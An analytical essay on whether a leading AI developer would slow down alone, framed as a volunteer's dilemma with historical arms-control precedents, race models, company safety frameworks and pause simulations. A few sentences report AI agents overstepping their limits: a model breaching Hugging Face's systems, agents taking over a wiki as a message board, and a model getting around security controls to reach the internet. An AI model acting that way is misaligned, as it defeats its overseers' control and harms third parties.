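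The political scientist Duncan Snidal objected in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a few middling states can also supply a common good. Suppose the good costs 100. A state that values it at 120 will pay for it alone. If that state declines and values the good at only 60, it won't pay alone, but it might share the cost with two others that value the good at 35 each. They could pay 46, 27 and 27, and all three would gain. No two of them together value the good at 100, so the arrangement would collapse if any one pulled out, which gives each a reason to stay in. Sharing the cost this way requires an agreement, which the players of a volunteer's dilemma can't make but states can negotiate.

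Snidal also pointed out that a dominant state may be strong enough to make the others pay. It then acts more like a government collecting taxes than a volunteer, and it may be exploiting the small. NATO is a mild example. In 2025 its members promised to spend 5% of national income on defence and related projects by 2035, a target that AFP's *NATO says defense spending rose 20 percent last year* (2026) attributes to pressure from President Donald Trump. The countries near Russia also had their own obvious motive to spend more. But Runje and Kotarski (2026), in *Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future*, cite research which found that presidents' public shaming of allies often backfires.

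### Giving up biological weapons

The United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which it had been developing since 1943, is a closer precedent for restraint than paying for an army, which is a different kind of burden. President Richard Nixon announced the decision in November 1969 and said it would hold whatever other countries did. He restricted research to defence, and in February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks.

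The government didn't think it was giving up much. According to the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), officials reviewing the policy doubted that the weapons had much military use. Germs act slowly, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had a selfish reason to discourage other countries from developing germ weapons, which could have given poorer ones a cheap way to threaten it. Nixon conceded less on weapons that the armed forces valued more. He kept the stockpile of chemical weapons, promising only not to use them first, and he exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American troops were using in Vietnam.

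Britain acted before the United States, abandoning its offensive biological weapons programme in the 1950s and proposing an international ban a few months before Nixon renounced them. The American decision made agreement much easier, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. More than 180 states have since joined, but the treaty has no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the truth in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never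 believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had just hidden their programme better.

On the American side, CIA officials kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against Nixon's order, and a Senate inquiry made this public in 1975. The violation was trivial next to the Soviet effort, but it meant that even the government that had volunteered couldn't be sure of its own compliance.

### Giving up destructive anti-satellite tests

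In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile fired from the ground, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to shelter. In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight to their target without first entering orbit.

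The pledge was narrow. The United States had last shot down a satellite in 2008, with a missile designed to intercept other missiles. It kept missiles of that type and can still test them against targets that aren't satellites. The pledge doesn't cover jamming, lasers, weapons placed in orbit, or shooting down a satellite in a war.

But the benefit was large. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, counted about 5,500 working satellites at the end of April 2022, of which more than 3,400 were American and fewer than 200 Russian. Debris threatens them all, so the United States had by far the most to lose.

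About three dozen other states made the same pledge, including every member of the European Union. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite with a direct-ascent missile, and of these only the United States has made the pledge. Most of the states that followed it gave up tests they had never conducted and probably never would have. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the pledge, with Russia and China voting against and India abstaining.

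No violation of the pledge is known, and one would be hard to hide because several countries and private companies track debris. But the absence of further tests in the first years after the pledge isn't strong evidence that it worked, because such tests were already rare. China had last destroyed a satellite in 2007 and India in 2019.

### Was the restraint cheap?

Both cases can be read as the leading power going first where it had little to lose from restraint. The best evidence is what the United States kept. In 1969 it gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones, and in 2022 it gave up one type of anti-satellite test but kept the missiles. Each time, the same government gave up what it could easily spare while keeping what it still wanted, so a general change of attitude in Washington can't explain why it gave up one and not the other.

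Low cost can't be the whole explanation, because the cost of restraint may have been nearly as low for the rivals that refused it. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it built up its biological arsenal anyway. Russia had just shown that its missile worked, so it had little need for another test. In the satellite case, the two countries differed more obviously in benefit than in cost. The ratio of benefit to cost, U/K, therefore explains who went first better than cost alone does. The United States was probably the strong player in 1969 as well, because a country that leads in expensive weapons has the most to lose from the spread of cheap ones.

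Neither case is a true volunteer's dilemma, though, because one country's restraint wasn't enough to secure the shared benefit. A secret Soviet arsenal was dangerous whatever the Americans destroyed, and any country's test can fill an orbit with debris. Much of the value of going first was in persuading others to follow, and it persuaded states with little to give up more readily than the states whose restraint mattered most. That is also the worry about the United States and China in AI.

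The two cases were chosen because a leading power did hold back, so they can show that this happens but not how often. They leave out every occasion when a leading power could have held back with little sacrifice and didn't. Both also involve the same country, and much of what we know about the size of the sacrifice comes from officials who were deciding whether to make it.

A fuller test would include other cases. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to give them up under the Baruch Plan, but only once a system of international control was in place. That is what the reading predicts when restraint would require a large sacrifice. In August 1985, however, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons on its own. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. So the more powerful country isn't always the first to show restraint,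 and the other may not follow.

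## Whether the leading AI developer is the low-cost player

The United States gave up biological weapons and destructive anti-satellite tests when it could easily do without them. People disagree about whether a leading AI developer could slow down as easily. Some argue that a leader can spend part of its lead on safety, which would make its cost of restraint, K, low. Others argue that the leader has the most revenue, investment and influence to lose, which would make its K the highest in the field. In the volunteer's dilemma, the strong player is the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, U/K, so it could be the leader or one of its followers.

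### A lead that can be spent on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

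A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI itself, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. The team's enmity, e, is 0 if it doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. In equilibrium the leader always wins, and its level of safety is:

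s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

The formula follows from the runner-up's choice. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an average payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is better when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the leader can raise its safety as far as Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to take more risk and overtake it.

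The table shows the resulting chance of disaster, 1 − s.

| Leader's gap over the runner-up | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, going from two teams to three shrinks the average gap from 1/3 to 1/4. At full enmity, the smaller gap raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 75%.

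The leader in this model is cautious, but it isn't a volunteer, because its lead lets it be cautious up to a point without giving anything up. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, which makes its AI more likely to work, and still win. If it chose 0.7 instead, the runner-up would do better to cut its own safety to just under 0.4 and win. The leader's average payoff would then fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance that the winning AI works would fall from 60% to 40%.

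The result partly holds when each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues find that more capable teams then choose more safety. With three teams and full enmity, a team whose capability is x sets its safety at x/3. Weak teams take the largest risks, since they would otherwise have little chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern for two states that can only pause or race, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A frontrunner that is likely to win even if it pauses gives up little by pausing. The temptation to race is greatest when the two states are almost level. A joint pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, because a state that pauses then has less to fear from losing.

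Some behavioural evidence is consistent with this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' position in the race affected how they played, and unsafe development was attractive when it offered a chance to catch up. But the best predictor of unsafe play was whether the opponent had just played unsafely. These findings come from exploratory analyses, and the participants had no investors or customers to answer to.

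### What a leader stands to lose

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues has a single finishing line and no income along the way, so it leaves out much of what a company would lose by slowing down. A leading developer can charge more for the best product, and its lead helps it raise money and recruit. Its country may also lose a security advantage if it slows down. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

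A follower has less of this to give up. Suppose a leader and a follower both value a lower risk at 100, and holding back reduces the leader's payoff by 60 and the follower's by 30. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and an asterisk marks a pure equilibrium.

| | Follower holds back | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 40, 70 | **40, 100 \*** |
| **Leader races** | **100, 70 \*** | 0, 0 |

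The follower is now the strong player, with a ratio of 3.3 against the leader's 1.7. The product of the losses from deviating is 60 × 70 = 4,200 when the follower holds back and 40 × 30 = 1,200 when the leader does, so risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which the follower holds back. The selection would switch only if the leader valued the lower risk at more than 200, twice as much as the follower does. The mixed equilibrium again favours the strong player, since the follower holds back 40% of the time and the leader 70%.

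The example assumes that restraint by either developer would lower the risk equally. That is doubtful, because a follower that slows down does nothing about the more capable system the leader is building. The example is therefore a reason not to equate the leader with the strong player, but it isn't a forecast that followers will slow down.

A leader that holds back might also lose influence. Amodei argues that a company known for responsible practices can push its rivals to adopt them, because they compete with it for staff and customers. He says this works better for the company in front. But he concedes that being in front also speeds up the whole field, and that a company further back can still have some of the same influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes that concession as a reason for Anthropic not to race for the lead. If a company keeps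 its influence after falling to second place, the loss of influence adds less to K than the argument for staying ahead requires.

Trusting oneself more than one's rivals raises K further. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then look like a bad bet. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related "saviour premium", which arises when players invest unequally in safety research. The most careful developer, which some people hope will stop first, may therefore have the strongest reason to stay ahead. Any developer can also persuade itself that it is the most careful.

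Much of the cost of restraint depends on what rivals do. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three identical labs that share a risk of catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk, by 0.083. Without competition for the prize, a lab that was impatient and ignored the risk it imposes on the others would refuse that month only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075. The competition must account for the rest, more than nine tenths of the 0.083.

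Gan assumes that the labs race at this speed and then makes the contest strong enough to explain it, so the split follows from an assumption rather than a measurement. The labs are also identical, so the model doesn't show whether a leader loses more than a follower. But it does separate two costs that K combines. A developer gets its product later even if everybody slows down, but it loses ground only if somebody doesn't. If the second cost is much larger, a developer could sincerely call for a general slowdown while refusing to start one.

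### Is there one leader?

Both arguments assume that one developer is clearly ahead, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all close to the front. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Outsiders can't easily tell which developer is ahead, because the companies' best models may be unreleased. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was still testing a model called Astra that it thought might have reached the company's highest category of cyber capability, and rivals had to guess how far ahead that put OpenAI.

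A leader that is only a few months ahead can't delay for long without losing much of its lead. If it is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up half the lead. The selection theories don't help much, since they require one player to have a clearly better cost-benefit ratio than the others.

The developer that would lose least by holding back may not be the most capable one. Google's large advertising business could make lost AI revenue easier to bear than it would be for a company that sells little besides AI. But AI may threaten that business, so Google could also have more to lose by falling behind.

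The United States as a whole has a clearer lead than any of its companies. Mowshowitz reads Amodei as arguing that the country has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and agrees. But if one American developer pauses for six months, it may fall behind two others even while the country stays ahead of China. To use the national lead for precautions, the American companies would have to slow down together. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some of the agreements this would require are legally difficult without government support.

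### What the developers have done

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. These people help decide how fast their companies move, so the statement is good evidence of how they see their position. It is weaker evidence of how much their companies would actually lose by slowing down alone, because signing did not commit anyone to anything.

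OpenAI slowed down on its own a few weeks later, after two security concerns. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

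OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. The one figure it gave that outsiders can interpret is that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. But OpenAI had limited choice, because its own safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

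Amodei's September essay then called on the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believed that an extra year or two for research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, U had risen. He was worried about the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing ability to build its successors.

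He proposed a plan with three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators**, who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- **Coordination among companies in democratic countries** on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- **Coordination between governments**, including authoritarian ones where possible.

Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to let the evaluators in. This doesn't oblige a company to train its models more slowly, although it exposes embarrassing facts and may create pressure to act on them. Amodei also described the evaluators as the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. The easier step was therefore partly preparation for the harder ones, since a company is unlikely to hold back in exchange for promises it can't check.

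Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that same month, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed. The companies were willing to accept audits together, but signing did not commit Google, xAI or Nvidia to slowing down.

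Anthropic took a more costly step on 30 November, when Amodei announced the pretraining delay of at least six weeks. The company also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it to research how to make later models more capable. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to work that included alignment. Its existing models stayed on sale, so the delay didn't directly reduce current revenue. Any cost lay in what Anthropic could sell later and in its position relative to its rivals.

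Amodei did not offer to go much further alone. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Later that day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These measures would also apply to the whole industry.

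### What the safety frameworks promise

The main developers publish frameworks that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's original framework came close to a promise to volunteer. If the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, it would pause, whatever its rivals were doing.

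Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators acted.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix covers three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models, broadly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

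| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival will have one soon | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All rivals that have such models, or soon will, can make a strong case of this kind | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
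| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The commitment in the first row closely resembles the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader is only as cautious as its lead allows. American companies are usually no more than a few months apart, so the clear evidence of a lead that the commitment requires will often be missing.

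There is no row for a rival that is close behind and has weak safeguards. A volunteer would be most useful in that situation, and Anthropic would lose the most by holding back. The policy still lets the company pause in other cases, and Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Judging by Amodei's description of the race, the November delay was probably a use of this discretion rather than a requirement of the appendix.

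OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release for any model with critical capabilities. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

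This clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards but doesn't require it to. The clause also didn't prevent the August slowdown, when the requirement for critical models applied. OpenAI may soon change these terms, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework that month.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the company's protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. In an earlier version, Google recommended some safeguards to the industry as a whole, because they would protect society effectively only if all the relevant organisations provided similar protection.

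These clauses fit the volunteer's dilemma badly. A player in that game should act when it expects nobody else to, and can stop once somebody else has acted. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly do the reverse in their frameworks. They promise more caution when their rivals are careful and reserve the right to be less cautious when their rivals aren't. Players behave this way in a stag hunt, where each will cooperate only if the others do. Roussel and colleagues call the corresponding case in their model "Trust", in which both states prefer a joint pause to a race, but each fears being the only one to pause. The main exception is Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead.

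### What this conduct suggests about cost

The steps that developers have taken alone are small compared with those they want everyone to take. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Even one year is almost nine times as long as the six-week minimum that Anthropic has promised. If companies take the steps that benefit them on balance, this pattern suggests that a developer near the front can bear a short delay alone but not a long one.

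Even the short delays may have been smaller sacrifices than they seem. Better security and alignment protect the company that invests in them, and OpenAI acted after its own models had caused trouble. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. RogerDearnaley says OpenAI's safety problems had already slowed it by about as much. If so, Anthropic could pause without losing much ground to that rival. Neither suggestion is supported by evidence from inside the company. The transfer of more than 100 employees is harder to explain as a normal break between models.

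Amodei claims that Anthropic has sacrificed revenue and part of its lead, but this doesn't settle whether the leading developer is the low-cost player. Mowshowitz responds that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases it had less choice than it appeared to. A developer that has slowed down also has a reason to exaggerate what it gave up, and one asking for regulation has a reason to exaggerate what it would lose by slowing down alone.

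The record also doesn't show that the leader is the low-cost player. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down within four months, and it isn't clear which of them was ahead. In a pure equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma, one would have slowed down and the other would have carried on. Two partial slowdowns fit better with each company having its own reasons for caution. OpenAI's reason was a series of security failures, which raised its U, and a company can have such failures whether or not it is in the lead.

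A developer's refusal to do more alone doesn't prove that K is high, either, because it could mean that U is low. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. A developer that believes this would turn down a long pause even if its K were low.

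## Whether restraint by the leader alone would be enough

In a volunteer's dilemma, one player's sacrifice secures the good for everyone. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it argued that AI doesn't work this way, because less careful developers would carry on. Whether Anthropic was right depends on how the danger arises and on how closely the leader's rivals follow it.

### Best efforts and weakest efforts

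In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer classified shared goods by how individual efforts combine. In one of his examples, the citizens of a low-lying island each build a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the weakest effort determines everyone's protection. In another, several missile batteries fire at a single incoming warhead. One hit saves everyone, so only the best effort counts. In other cases efforts add up, as the allies' units of defence did in Olson and Zeckhauser's example.

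The volunteer's dilemma belongs with the missile batteries. One phone call ends the power cut, however many neighbours stay on the sofa.

AI restraint is closer to the dikes if any developer that keeps racing will cause the harm. Suppose five developers are all on course to build a system that nobody can control. If four stop, the fifth still builds it. The four have changed who builds it and perhaps when, but everyone still faces the disaster.

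Some harms depend only on the developer that causes them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, besides breaching Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. It could have prevented these incidents by restraining its own agents, whatever its rivals did.

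Many risks lie between these extremes. Suppose each of three developers has a 10% chance of causing the same disaster, independently of the others. If all three race, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If one stops, it falls to 19%, so one developer's restraint removes about 30% of the risk. But if each has a 90% chance, one developer's restraint only lowers the total from 99.9% to 99%. The more certain a developer is that racing ends in disaster, the less it can expect to achieve by stopping alone, unless its example persuades others to stop.

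### When one volunteer might not be enough

A small extension of the game, meant only as an illustration, allows for this. Let s be the probability that one player's restraint secures the good when nobody else holds back. A player who acts alone then gets s × U − K on average, and a player who does nothing gets 0. Acting alone pays only if:

s × U > K

In Diekmann's game s is 1, so a player with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 40 gains 60 by acting alone. If s is 0.3, roughly its value when three developers each carry a 10% risk, the expected benefit is only 30. The player would then lose 10 by acting alone, so it would not act even if it were certain that nobody else would. This changes the game from a volunteer's dilemma to either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how much a second player's restraint would add.

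Dividing both sides by U gives s > K/U, so players with a high U/K can tolerate more doubt about whether their restraint will work. In the running example, the strong player, with a cost of 20, will act alone if s is above 0.2, but the weak player, with a cost of 80, will do so only if s is above 0.8. Moderate doubt, with s between these values, therefore removes the wasteful equilibrium that the original game allows and leaves only the one in which the strong player acts.

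The players may also have different values of s. In the earlier example of a leader and a follower, the follower was the strong player because it gave up 30 by holding back, while the leader gave up 60, for a benefit of 100 to each. But the follower's restraint is less likely to work, since the leader has the more capable system. If s is 0.7 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower, the leader gains 10 by holding back alone and the follower loses 10. Only the leader would then volunteer, even though its sacrifice is twice as large.

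These values are invented, but the example partly restores the case for expecting the leader to act, because it shows that a developer can have the most to give up and still be the only one whose restraint is worth anything. The case is still demanding, since this leader would stay in the race if s were below 0.6.

### How long a pause delays the frontier

Slowing down usually postpones a dangerous capability instead of preventing it, so s depends largely on how long one party can delay it. Suppose a leader is g months ahead and pauses for d months while its rivals keep their speed. As a first estimate, this delays the frontier, the best capability any developer has reached, by d or g months, whichever is smaller.

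Suppose a leader is three months ahead and pauses for six. For the first three months, nobody passes the point where it stopped. The runner-up then catches up and takes the lead, so each later capability arrives three months later than it would have without the pause. The last three months of the pause add no further delay, and the leader resumes three months behind.

A leader that pauses longer than its lead therefore keeps bearing the burden of restraint without lowering the risk any further, unless its pause changes what rivals do. The conditional pause that Irving defends limits this burden, because the company resumes if nobody follows. Irving doesn't think getting companies to agree to a conditional pause is necessarily easier than getting them to simply pause. A conditional pause commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. But a company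 that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else.

A long pause could also weaken the leader's influence over rivals, which Amodei associates with being in front. Under the timing rule, though, the leader falls behind only once the pause has lasted longer than its lead.

### How far behind the rivals are

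For a single American company, g may be close to zero. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot on that index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to them than any Gemini model had been since February. If those scores reflected the companies' real positions, a pause by Anthropic or OpenAI alone would not have delayed the frontier.

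The lead over China is longer. Estimates of it often rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because many of the best are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time and found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared the length of the tasks open and closed models can complete.

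| Follower | Basis of comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Open models in general | Mozilla, length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity | Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

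The gap varies with the skill tested and the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A leader that releases its models late has a longer lead than the public scores show.

In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolation is fragile because a follower that learns partly by copying may slow down as it runs out of things to copy.

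Under the timing rule, a joint six-month pause by every American developer would delay the frontier by about three months if Kimi's 93 days is the right gap, and by the full six months if the cybersecurity figure is right. A pause by one company alone would delay it much less.

### Followers that learn from the leader

The rule assumes that rivals keep their speed, but some of them depend on the leader's work. One way they use it is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750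 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model made by Alibaba. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Such a follower would slow down if the leader did, though it isn't clear by how much. Distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. An American official quoted by AsiaOne said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and listed it alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

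tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that the important figure is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States. The derived part includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage.

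A variation on the earlier example shows how much this could matter. The leader again has a three-month lead and pauses for six months. The follower can still learn from the leader's last model, so it draws level after three months as before. Suppose its speed then halves because it has nobody to learn from. When the leader resumes at month six, the follower is ahead by only a month and a half of normal progress, and the leader catches up by month nine. The delay to the frontier is three months when the follower first draws level, but by month nine it has grown to six months, the full length of the pause.

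This works only if the follower has no one else to learn from. If Anthropic pauses alone, Chinese developers can turn to OpenAI's newer models, so their dependence on American work strengthens the case for a joint American slowdown much more than the case for a lone one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the case for a joint slowdown in *How to pace the US frontier*, arguing that if the American government required its companies to slow down, Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

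The same dependence makes the lead less secure. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of the gap overnight by distilling American models or stealing their weights. On this view, the real American advantage is computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research roughly 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

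If that is right, a steady slowdown is better for the leader than a pause. American laboratories could work at about 53% of full speed and still match the pace of China's own research. Over six months they would make a little over three months' normal progress, which would delay the frontier by almost three months and preserve their lead. A complete six-month pause by a leader three months ahead of an independent rival would delay the frontier by about as much but leave the leader behind. Parrack considers several ways the advantage could fail, such as China pooling its computing power when American companies can't, or export controls on chips breaking down.

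### What the simulations measure

In the timing rule, d is the delay in reaching a capability, which can be much shorter or longer than the measure a company announces. Three posts from late 2026 estimate this delay for the steps Anthropic took or proposed in November.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives projections from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The projections use two milestones, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) that could fully automate AI research and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) that could automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's latest model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI).

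| Measure | What it delays | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research | SAR | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| | TED-AI | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | SAR | About 2 months (Lifland) |
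| | TED-AI | About 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

The six-week delay has so little effect because it postpones only one training run while research continues. Anthropic can presumably start the run in January with better methods than it would have used in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even an effect several times larger than the estimate would be well short of six weeks.

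A waiting period applies to every new model. Each model therefore reaches the researchers late, which slows work on its successor, and the delays accumulate. This explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two sets of figures. More generations of models come before superintelligence than before an automated researcher, so the same 14-day wait delays an automated researcher by two weeks and superintelligence by 37 days.

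The total delay may be shorter than the sum of the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies 14 days by six generations of models and gets 84 days. This assumes no progress during the waits, and Häggström offers it as a generous figure. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one, and the delay is less than half as long.

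Restricting research itself does more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power this way. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine such a limit with a rule that companies use only older models for research. The limit would slow progress immediately, and the rule would have more effect later.

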